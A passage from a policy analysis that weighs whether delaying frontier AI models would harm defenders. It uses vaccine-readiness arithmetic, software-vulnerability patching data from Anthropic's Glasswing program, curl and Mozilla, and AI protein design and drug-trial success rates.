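These figures assume that a delay in AI capability postpones the defense by just as long, which is close to a worst case. Amodei's wait would not stop vaccine designers from using a new model on the day of its release, and the two estimates by Gould and Bostock are for the arrival of superintelligence, not of a model good enough to design this vaccine. The result also depends heavily on the other two numbers. With a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an outbreak and 100,000 lives at stake, a year's delay adds 300 expected deaths instead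 of 30,000.

The formula understates the harm of a delay in one respect, because it treats a vaccine as either ready or not. If an outbreak starts at month 18, a trial that began on time has six months left, and one that began a year late has eighteen. The formula treats these two cases the same, since neither vaccine is ready, but doctors would get the first vaccine sooner.

The strongest objection to the readiness argument is that AI supplies only a design, while readiness also requires trials and a stockpile that someone has to pay for. A company may see little reason to run a large trial of a vaccine against a disease that nobody has. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would have funded the trial and the stockpile, the expected loss from a year's delay would fall from 30,000 deaths to 3,000. If the design would have sat in a journal until an outbreak began, the delay would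 lose almost nothing beyond the time the design would have saved at that point.

Advocates of defensive technology supply some of the evidence for this answer. Buterin argues that many defenses are public goods, which benefit many people but have no obvious way to make money, and he devotes much of his essay to how people might fund them. He also imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which software updates let pocket air testers detect the new virus within about a day, and instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. But most people rely on air filters already in place, which help end the outbreak in two months, along with masks and infected people staying at home. People had prepared by buying and installing the testers and filters years earlier, as well as by designing them.

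*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that AI companies invest mostly in making general-purpose models more capable, and that defensive systems for computer security need their own investment. If so, faster progress in general-purpose AI would not automatically improve preparedness for an attack.

This answer reduces the expected loss from a delay but does not eliminate it. Even a small chance of funding can mean a large expected loss when millions of lives are at stake, and a better design might attract money that a mediocre one would not. The answer also suggests that funding existing vaccines could be a cheap way to save lives. If a government paid to have an existing vaccine of equal value ready a year early, it would save the same 30,000 expected lives that the delay was supposed to lose, and it could do this whether or not anyone slowed AI.

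### New finds can go to the front of the queue

The earlier backlog calculation gave every fix equal weight, but engineers who learn of a flaw that lets attackers take over hospital servers will stop other work to fix it.

Suppose engineers have a backlog of 5,000 flaws, each of which would cause $2,000 of damage a year if left unfixed, or $10 million in total. They fix 100 a month, so clearing the backlog would take more than four years. A better AI model then finds one more flaw in a program that millions of businesses use. This flaw would cause $20 million of damage a year, so fixing it first would prevent twice as much annual damage as clearing the entire backlog. If the model arrived a year late, engineers would still fix 1,200 flaws that year, so counting fixes would show no loss. But the businesses would suffer an extra $20 million of damage, and that loss would be the same if the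 backlog were 50,000 flaws.

However, engineers can fix the worst flaw first only if a reviewer has picked it out from thousands of reports. In May 2026 the office of Representative Bob Latta (2026) released a letter to the US National Cyber Director warning that AI could discover and exploit flaws at a scale that existing processes are "not equipped to handle". The letter asks for a plan to coordinate the large volume of reports. In early figures from Anthropic's Glasswing program, reviewers had assessed 28 percent of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. If they had chosen at random, even the most dangerous of these flaws would have had only a 28 percent chance of being checked.

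Reviewers can do better than chance when AI helps them sort. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 alarmed the White House because it could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. An attacker can use a proof of concept as a blueprint, but it can also show a security team how to protect its systems and help a reviewer tell a real flaw from a false alarm. So a better model might find the worst flaw and help get it noticed. But since Stamos's letter says other available models can write proofs of concept too, reviewers would have some of this help during a delay.

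The $20 million figure, however, assumes that attackers find the flaw during the year of delay. If finding it takes a model that no one has yet, the flaw may do no damage until that model arrives, in which case the delay adds little to the damage. The order-of-work argument is therefore strongest for flaws that defenders have missed and that attackers already know about or could find with patience.

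Another way to deal with the worst flaws is to let defenders look for them first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) describes an executive order that would have given trusted federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure up to 90 days of early access to frontier models. President Trump had planned to sign it on May 21, but his administration pulled it hours beforehand, reportedly because of objections that it could hinder American leadership in AI. Latta's letter also asks for wider access for trusted defenders. Early access could offset a delay in a model's public release, but not a delay in building the model, because defenders can't use it until it is built.

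### A delay that is free today may not stay free

Even if a delay would do no harm under today's conditions, those conditions may change before the delay ends. Suppose existing models find 100 useful flaws a month, engineers can fix 40, and 300 are already waiting to be fixed. A better model would find 300 a month. The engineers would not benefit from it now, so an official who looked only at the present would conclude that delaying it would do no harm.

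Three months later the engineers adopt a tool that lets them fix 160 flaws a month. By then the backlog has grown to 480, but they now fix 60 more flaws each month than existing models find, so they clear it by month 11. After that they could still fix 160 flaws a month, but existing models find only 100 new ones. A 12-month delay therefore means 60 fewer fixes, and an 18-month delay means 420 fewer. The engineers can't make these up later because they will already be working at full capacity once the better model arrives.

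This result complicates the case for using a delay to speed up uptake. If companies successfully shifted effort from AI research to resilience, as Fist and colleagues propose, engineers would work through the backlog faster and need better discovery sooner. The delay would have done some good by then, but each further month would do more harm than the last official estimate had allowed for.

One answer from supporters of a delay is that the limit may move to another slow stage instead of back to discovery. If customers could install only 50 fixes a month, engineers who wrote 160 would create a new backlog of uninstalled patches, and better models for finding flaws would still be of little use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many limits lie outside the technology, this outcome is more likely in medicine than in software, where the next slow stage may be something AI can also speed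 up.

The other answer is to make the delay adjustable. Leicht's definition of pacing includes going faster when security is in good shape. An agency could track how much useful work the engineers have left and lift the restriction before they run out, but it would have to act early. In the example, engineers at month 3 have enough in the backlog to last until month 11. If developers need six months to train and release the better model, the agency has to lift the restriction by month 5, when 360 flaws remain in the backlog and the delay still seems harmless.

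For vaccines, the warning would have to come even earlier. If an agency waited until trial sites had run out of good designs to test, it would be more than two years too late, because a new design would require months to build the model and then a 24-month trial.

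## Software security: is finding flaws or fixing them the limit?

Software has provided something close to a real test of the backlog argument, because AI quickly became much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. If finding flaws had been the limit, fixes should have risen at roughly the same rate. They did at some companies that scanned their own code, but in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the repairs, fixes fell far behind discoveries.

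### What happened to Glasswing's findings

In Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organizations to use on their own software, and scanned open-source projects itself. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work in any detail.

By May 22, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked the 1,752 open-source findings mentioned earlier, all of which the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6 percent were real, but that reviewers agreed only 62.4 percent were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. Maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, also rated serious.

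Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on how fast they could find them.

The low number of patches in May has some less worrying explanations. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, which may well take longer to fix.

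Five months later the first explanation had lost most of its force. These are the totals on Anthropic's dashboard for flaws of every severity:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects involved | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws since patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures were still the latest at the end of that month. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those reports would have remained unpatched. Some of them were surely false alarms or duplicates, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without checking them first, often because maintainers asked for everything at once. Anthropic has since stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates.

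The dashboard figures also suggest that patching is slower than human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step" in getting flaws reported. Between August 26 and November 2, the number of reviewed findings rose from 5,008 to 6,376, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). That is about 600 a month, while maintainers patched about 100 a month (532 between May 22 and November 2). The patch count lags and misses some fixes, but this is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. If reviewers worked faster, most of the extra reports would probably wait for maintainers instead.

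### The dispute over the number of fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks Glasswing's results are far worse than Anthropic's launch announcement led people to expect. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity compares the 37,966 findings with just 217 marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 202 fixes in early September, so Garrity counts only 15 new ones in two months, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. He also points to 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

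The German site KIberblick confirmed these numbers against the dashboard but disputes VulnCheck's reading of them (*Glasswing*, 2026). Maintainers had released patches for 629 reported flaws, but the ledger listed only 217 of them as "fixed". VulnCheck had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches. By the patch count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in the two months, not 15.

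The 37,966 is also the wrong denominator for judging how well maintainers are coping, because it includes every crash or suspected flaw that the models produced, most of which maintainers have never seen. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, maintainers have patched 12 percent by the dashboard's count and 4 percent by the ledger's. KIberblick similarly notes that Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real applies only to the roughly 17 percent that outside firms have reviewed. The 94.2 percent also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

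Both critics have something to sell or promote. VulnCheck's article ends with an advertisement for its own products, as KIberblick notes. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI flaw-hunting project, which has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects and says 80 percent have been fixed. It attributes this to checking each finding and attaching proof before a maintainer sees it. The comparison is loose with so few reports, but the result is what we would expect if maintainers can handle a modest number of well-supported reports and struggle with thousands.

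The choice between 4 and 12 percent matters little to the question of what limits defense. Most of the reported flaws remain unpatched either way, and finding flaws faster would not have changed that.

Garrity's other complaint, that the flaws are unimpressive, matters more. He has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalog of software flaws) to Anthropic's work, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. This may mean that the models mostly find flaws of little use to attackers. It may also mean that private reporting is working, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them.

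From all sources, about 300 CVEs a day were published in 2026, for a total of 93,450 by November 9. The 442 are about 0.5 percent of that total, so software teams would have had a great deal to fix even without Glasswing.

### Why checking takes so long at curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has described the project's growing load of security reports in unusual detail. In September 2025 the project got three or four a week, and a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them, he wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). During one stretch in October 2026 about ten arrived every day, roughly twenty times the earlier rate, according to his *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

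The reports have also improved. At the beginning of 2026 Stenberg stopped paying rewards for them, after AI tools had flooded the project with reports of invented functions and crashes that never happened. By October he was objecting to calling AI-assisted reports "slop", because they were now "typically accurate and correct", though much too long (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*).

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October talk, notes that assessing a report takes hours to days, that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the curl team has confirmed a flaw. Better reports probably take longer because maintainers can dismiss an invented bug by looking for the code it describes, but for a real one they have to work out whether it could ever hurt a user. The earlier example of the volunteers assumed that a more capable AI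 might cut the time needed to check each report, but at curl, better AI has so far raised both the number of reports and the time each one takes.

Anthropic's newer service, OSS Scanner, moves even more of this work to maintainers by sending them the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with their serious reports. Curl signed up, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The 19 rejections that VulnCheck cited came from an early count of this batch. After reviewing all 45, Stenberg accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

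The batch is a poor test of Anthropic's 94.2 percent figure, because no outside firm had reviewed the batch and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as even a low-severity flaw. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low. Curl is also among the most thoroughly examined programs, so a new scanner probably has less to find there than in neglected code. Still, the maintainers spent days on the batch and had eleven of the bugs left to fix on November 18. Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if later findings are just as trivial.

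Overload among curl's maintainers has already made the software's users slightly less safe. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help with them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers a little longer to exploit each flaw before a fix is released. He saw no way to avoid this because all the key maintainers were "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink".

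At the moment, curl would gain little from a model that is better at finding flaws, but it might gain a lot from one that could judge which bugs endanger real users, because its maintainers are short of time for that work. Stenberg's slides describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. If the next generation of models is better at this, delaying it would delay help with curl's slowest stage, and the existing backlog of reports would not make that delay harmless.

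### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have put more staff or computing time into the second effort, so the better model may not explain the whole increase. But because the engineers were able to fix what the better model found, the limit had been finding flaws, and a delay to Mythos Preview would have left many of those 271 in the browser for longer.

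By May, other companies had reported results similar to Anthropic's. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, contained over five times the usual number of patches. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws in its products and cloud services several times faster than before.

Anthropic says the difference from open source arises because a company that scans its own code can assign paid engineers to what it finds, while a volunteer has to handle a stranger's report through a formal disclosure process. The company can also test a suspected flaw on its own systems and decide how urgent it is.

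One comparison suggests that who owns the code can matter more to patching than the strength of the model. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic considered less able than Mythos Preview to find the most sophisticated flaws. The open-source maintainers who received Mythos Preview's findings had patched 97 by then. Companies can therefore find plenty to fix in their own code without the best available model, which reduces the loss from a delay even where fixing is fast.

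The largest figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" might be anything from a dangerous flaw to a badly chosen setting, and the article does not give the number found by AI or the time the work took. Still, the total shows that a well-funded company can make thousands of repairs to systems it controls.

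*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026. The count comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. It is unclear how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Some partners may therefore have gone from finding too few flaws to finding more than they could fix within a few months.

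### From a patch to a protected machine

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites and run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have patched it, but each device stays exposed until its manufacturer builds the new version into an update and the device installs it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers fix it, and warns that this doesn't guarantee the fix will be widely installed.

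How much the last step matters depends on who controls the machine. A browser can usually update itself, and a cloud company can fix a flaw on its own servers without asking its customers to do anything. A hospital or a factory may have to test a patch first, find a time to shut the system down, or wait for the supplier of old equipment.

The best recent evidence on installing fixes is Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. It tracked how organizations dealt with flaws on a list kept by the US agency CISA. The list contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so nobody needed better AI to find them. Organizations fully dealt with just 26 percent of these flaws, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), and the typical time to fully resolve one rose from 32 days to 43. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* uses the increase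 to argue that the capacity to fix flaws has stagnated while findings multiply.

In the same data, exploited software flaws were the way in for 31 percent of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon's researchers attributed this more to organizations failing to keep up with patches than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Verizon wrote that there is often "not enough time for patching all of them", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

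Part of the slowdown reflects a heavier workload, since the median organization had about 50 percent more of these critical flaws to deal with than the year before. The security company Qualys, which supplied more than a billion patching records for the study, believes defenders are working harder than ever and still falling further behind (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys sells tools for managing such flaws, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the rise in completion times supports it.

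Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so they show that installation was already slow before the 2026 surge in findings but don't cover any effect the surge has had on it.

The averages also hide large differences between organizations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge" organizations, which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Some of them may have made a reasonable bet that they were not worth an attacker's trouble. Murphy and Stone argue that this bet will no longer hold because AI makes each attack cheaper, and that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough because attackers will also exploit new flaws sooner. Faster patching and sturdier software would help these organizations, but finding more flaws would add to a list they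 already can't get through.

Better discovery can help even an organization that never installs patches if it lets developers find and fix flaws before they release a program. Anthropic expects this to be the main long-run benefit of models like Mythos Preview. The benefit would arrive slowly, as organizations replace old software with new, and delaying better models would postpone the part that existing models can't provide.

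### Which defenders could wait

On November 2, open-source maintainers had 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch (5,087 − 629). Roughly estimated, clearing that backlog at 100 fixes a month would take nearly four years, even if no new flaws were found.

The true figure could be far smaller, since only items worth fixing should count. If the share of real vulnerabilities were as low as in curl's batch of 45, about 11 percent, roughly 500 would remain, enough to occupy maintainers for five months. But existing models would keep finding flaws during a delay. They added nearly 6,000 candidates a month between early September and early November. Even at curl's rate, that is about 650 real vulnerabilities a month, more than six times as many as maintainers were fixing. Open-source projects as a group therefore meet the backlog condition by a wide margin, at least when measured by the number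 of fixes.

They may not meet it on the importance of those fixes. Any sensible maintainer would fix a flaw like the one in wolfSSL first, and a later model might find others that Mythos Preview can't. But different models are increasingly finding the same bugs, which is why Anthropic will shorten its deadline for publishing serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports made from January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If rediscovery is common, holding back one new model loses fewer unique findings than the total number of flaws it would find. Attackers may then also find the flaws in the backlog before anyone fixes them, so a long backlog is dangerous even if it makes a delay look harmless.

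Organizations that run other people's software and install patches slowly meet the condition most clearly. They leave known, exploited flaws unaddressed, and many could reduce their risk for years without any new discovery. Better AI would help them mainly by testing and installing patches or replacing old systems, so a delay would hurt them only to the extent that it held back that help.

Mozilla did not meet the condition when Mythos Preview arrived. Other companies also fail to meet it if they own their code, employ people to repair it and can update their users or servers quickly, unless the new models have already found more flaws than their engineers can fix. A delay would leave these companies less protected almost at once. They are few compared with the organizations that use software, but each fix by a browser maker or cloud provider protects a very large number of people.

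## Biological defense: is design or delivery the limit?

Vaccinating a country takes longer than fixing millions of computers, which a browser maker can do overnight. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published, Amodei worried that capable AI might let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials, whereas defending against those weapons would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

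Amodei was questioning whether open access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, not estimating what defenders would lose from a delay. But if most of the work is operational, faster design shortens the wait only a little. How much it helps depends on the defense. Respirators and air filters already exist, and many vaccines and drugs against known pathogens are candidates that still need trials. For a pathogen no one has seen before, someone must design a specific vaccine or drug before testing can begin.

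### Equipment that needs no new AI

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. Building owners can also filter the air in a whole room, or install far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light destroys airborne germs but barely penetrates human skin. None of this equipment is specific to a particular virus, so people could use it against a new pathogen from the first day.

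The Institute for Progress, which sees physical capacity as the limit on biological defense, has proposed ways to get more of this equipment into use. oliviahelens, a blogger who works on biosecurity there and helped write the proposals, lists them. Congress would pay for a permanent reserve of respirators and give building owners incentives to clean their air. The health department would fund large trials of far-UVC lamps and glycol vapors, which both disinfect air. It would also recommend changes to ASHRAE Standard 241, which covers controlling airborne infection in buildings.

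These proposals suggest that the limit differs by product. For respirators, it is buying and storing them. Far-UVC lamps still need testing, because few owners will install them widely without evidence that they prevent infections in real buildings. The proposals contain no figures for respirators in stock or lamps installed, so we can't tell from them how much work remains.

Better AI might eventually design a cheaper lamp, but someone would still have to install it in one building after another. Governments can already order more respirators. For this equipment, delaying AI capability by a year would do almost no harm to defenders.

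### What AI now does in the laboratory

Much of the recent progress in AI protein design has been in binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target. A binder that attaches to the right part of a virus might keep it out of human cells, or help a test detect it. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, had 24 to 48 hours to design binders for 16 target proteins. The models chose where on each protein to bind, installed open-source design programs and ranked their own results. Two outside laboratories then made and measured the designs without knowing which model had produced them.

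Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27 percent) bound their targets. The designs included binders for 14 of the 15 targets that the laboratories could measure. For the protein RBX1, 28 of the models' 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

OpenAI reported similar work in November. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the count as 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9 percent. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, had reported 19 percent. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of OpenAI's proteins by reasoning and writing code, but specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In a second experiment, models redesigned the parts of six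 nanobodies (small antibodies) that grip their targets, and 128 of 182 new versions bound.

These results show how fast design has become, but a delay would hold back only what the next model adds. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much that might be. When each Claude model worked on all its targets at once, 26.7 percent of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 22.6 percent of Opus 4.8's. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, with almost three times the computing budget per target, its rate rose to 35.1 percent. In this test, concentrating an existing model on one problem helped more than switching to a better model. The design programs were also open source, so laboratories could keep using them even if the leading AI companies slowed down.

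A protein that binds its target in a laboratory is still far from being a medicine. It may fail to stop an infection, cause a harmful immune reaction or break down within hours. Most of the targets in Anthropic's experiment were human proteins, so the results provide little evidence of how well the designs would work against viruses.

Vaccines need antigens rather than binders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, supports several AI projects to find them. *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* (Cherian and Hebbeler) describes using AI to find immune targets for vaccines against the Nipah and Lassa viruses, and using protein-modeling software to design new antigens. CEPI also supports a tool that helps researchers prioritize virus families.

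According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, CEPI is also exploring machine learning to help run small, automated factories that could make messenger RNA vaccines near an outbreak. If manufacturing turned out to be the limit and this approach worked, delaying the AI behind it would delay help where defenders need it most.

### Candidates waiting for trials and buyers

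Most of the time and money in drug development is spent after scientists have found a promising drug. Santoro (2026), in a ProMarket article on AI-designed drugs, puts development at ten to fifteen years and about $2.6 billion per drug that reaches the market, including spending on failures. An average Phase 1 trial costs about $4 million. Phase 2, the first real test of whether most drugs work, averages about $13 million, and Phase 3 averages $20 million and often costs far more. These are averages across all drugs, and a vaccine trial with tens of thousands of healthy volunteers could cost much more.

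Early drug development can take much longer than the one month of design in the vaccine example. Santoro gives four to six years as the traditional time from choosing a biological target to having a candidate ready for its first safety tests. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, reports doing this in about eighteen months. If the ten to fifteen years include this early work, Insilico's speed would shorten the whole process by roughly a quarter to a third. That is a large gain, but it came from existing AI. Future models could remove at most the remaining eighteen months, unless they also shortened the trials.

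Even a candidate that does well in early trials may stall if no one expects to profit from it. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange writes that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Moulange calls this a market failure. A better design program would not have changed which vaccine was more profitable. Moulange also criticizes scientists for announcing AI tools to "accelerate vaccine development" without checking whether vaccine developers need them.

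An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows what can happen when vaccine candidates remain unlicensed. The Bundibugyo virus, which scientists identified in 2007, caused the outbreak. By September 13, 2026, health authorities had reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). Vaccine candidates existed but none was licensed, and CEPI was funding outbreak forecasts to help researchers run trials quickly.

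Design may still have been a limit, since the existing candidates may fail and a more promising one might have attracted money for trials years ago. But no one got a vaccine licensed in the nineteen years after the virus was identified, and for most of that time there were few patients to test one on and few buyers. Moulange notes that more than 1,500 known pathogens infect people. Funders cannot pay for large trials against all of them, so faster design would probably add more candidates than licensed vaccines.

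### Would better candidates free up trials?

Much of the time and money spent on trials goes to candidates that fail. AI could help scientists choose candidates that are more likely to succeed, so more trials could succeed even if each takes just as long.

Suppose there is enough money and staff to take 20 candidates a year through trials, and one in ten succeeds, yielding two products a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the same trials yield four. Delaying that AI by a year means two fewer products, which trials already at full capacity cannot make up later. A backlog of 5,000 candidates would not help if they were no better than today's. This is a serious problem for the claim that delay does little harm, because in this example better AI raises the output of the slowest stage.

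If a fraction *p* of candidates now succeeds in trials, better selection can multiply the number of products by at most 1/*p*. The limit is tenfold if one in ten succeeds but only threefold if one in three does, so better selection can help less with defenses that already do fairly well in trials.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for example, had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Their explanation centers on predictive validity, which is how closely the results of an early test, such as one on mice, match what happens in people. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the early test has no predictive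 value and 1 means it ranks drug candidates perfectly.

In their model, each test changes the odds that a surviving candidate is a good one:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of good candidates kept ÷ share of bad candidates kept).

In the example above, raising the success rate from one in ten to two in ten improves the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, so the test must pass good candidates 2.25 times as often as bad ones. A test that passes 90 percent of good candidates and 40 percent of bad ones would do this. Out of 100 candidates, 10 of them good, it would pass 9 good and 36 bad, so one in five of those entering trials would be good. Even a mediocre test can therefore double the number of successes from the same number of trial places. But this test rejects more than half of the candidates, so it helps only if designers supply enough of them. Filling 20 trial places would take about 44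 candidates instead of 20.

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley modeled, raising the correlation between a test's results and the outcome it predicts by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. In one simulation, scientists had to screen 14 candidates for each success when they used a single test with a correlation of 0.9, and 70 when they used three tests that each had a correlation of 0.6. When the correlation was very low, even screening thousands of times more candidates hardly helped.

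The model also shows why high success rates in the laboratory can mislead. An early test may predict the next laboratory test well but still poorly predict results in patients. AI clearly predicts binding better than chance. In Anthropic's experiment, 49 percent of the designs that AI models ranked first bound their targets, compared with 27 percent of all designs. But binding is a laboratory measurement, and most drugs that fail in people had already looked good in the laboratory.

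Trial results are a better test. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a first analysis of companies built around AI, found that 80 to 90 percent of their molecules succeeded in Phase 1, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, close to the historical average. Santoro attributes the same figures to a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules. If Phase 3 success rates match past rates, the chance that a molecule entering trials reaches the market roughly doubles, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent.

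That would not double the output of the same trials, though it resembles the doubling in the example. Almost all of the gain comes in Phase 1, so more molecules go on to the expensive later phases. Suppose there is room for 20 Phase 3 trials. The table uses Santoro's average costs and shows how many earlier trials it takes to fill those places. The first row uses the historical success rates (about 50 percent in Phase 1 and 40 percent in Phase 2). The last row is hypothetical.

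| Success rates | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical: 50%, then 40% | 100 | 50 | 20 | $1.45 billion |
| AI-discovered: 85%, then 40% | 59 | 50 | 20 | $1.29 billion |
| If AI doubled Phase 2 success: 50%, then 80% | 50 | 25 | 20 | $0.93 billion |

All three rows yield the same number of finished drugs, because the same number of candidates enters Phase 3 with the same chance of succeeding there. With AI's actual record, spending falls by about 11 percent. If money were the only limit, that saving would pay for about 13 percent more drugs. Better Phase 2 results would save over three times as much, and better Phase 3 results would increase the number of finished drugs directly.

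The data company PitchBook makes a more favorable comparison for Phase 2. It also puts the success rate of AI-focused companies at about 40 percent, but compares this with a current industry average of 29 percent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If that gap were real and lasting, the same number of Phase 2 trials would produce over a third more successes. But PitchBook counted only ten completed trials. Even if all ten had been in Phase 2, a 40 percent rate would mean four successes, compared with about three at the industry average.

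Phase 3 results for AI-designed drugs are only starting to arrive. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that as of October none had full approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and named rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a lung disease, as the furthest along. It did well in a mid-stage trial. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its leading AI-discovered candidate in 2025 when early signs that it worked did not hold up.

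Whether later AI models will pick candidates that succeed in Phase 2 and Phase 3 depends partly on why current ones don't. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell tells Lubroth that computing in biology often lacks data rather than better algorithms, and that new data can be slow to produce. Feeding AI data from poor biological models, he says, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". If he is right, a year's delay in general AI would matter less than a year's delay in collecting good patient data. He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data and use AI to get more out of it.

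Infectious diseases may also be easier to develop drugs for than the average disease. Scannell suggests that aiming a drug at a single molecular target may be the right approach for viral infections, though it has disappointed in psychiatry and in many diseases of old age. Scientists usually know which virus they want to stop and can often see which of its proteins to attack. AI could therefore help more with antivirals and vaccines than the general drug figures suggest. It could also help less, if those products already succeed often enough to leave less room for improvement. There have been too few trials so far to tell, and most were for other diseases.

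### A pathogen no one has seen

There is no backlog of defenses against a new pathogen, so each day of design adds a day to the wait. Under its 100 Days Mission, CEPI aims to have a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat appearing. Three months of design would use up nearly all of that time.

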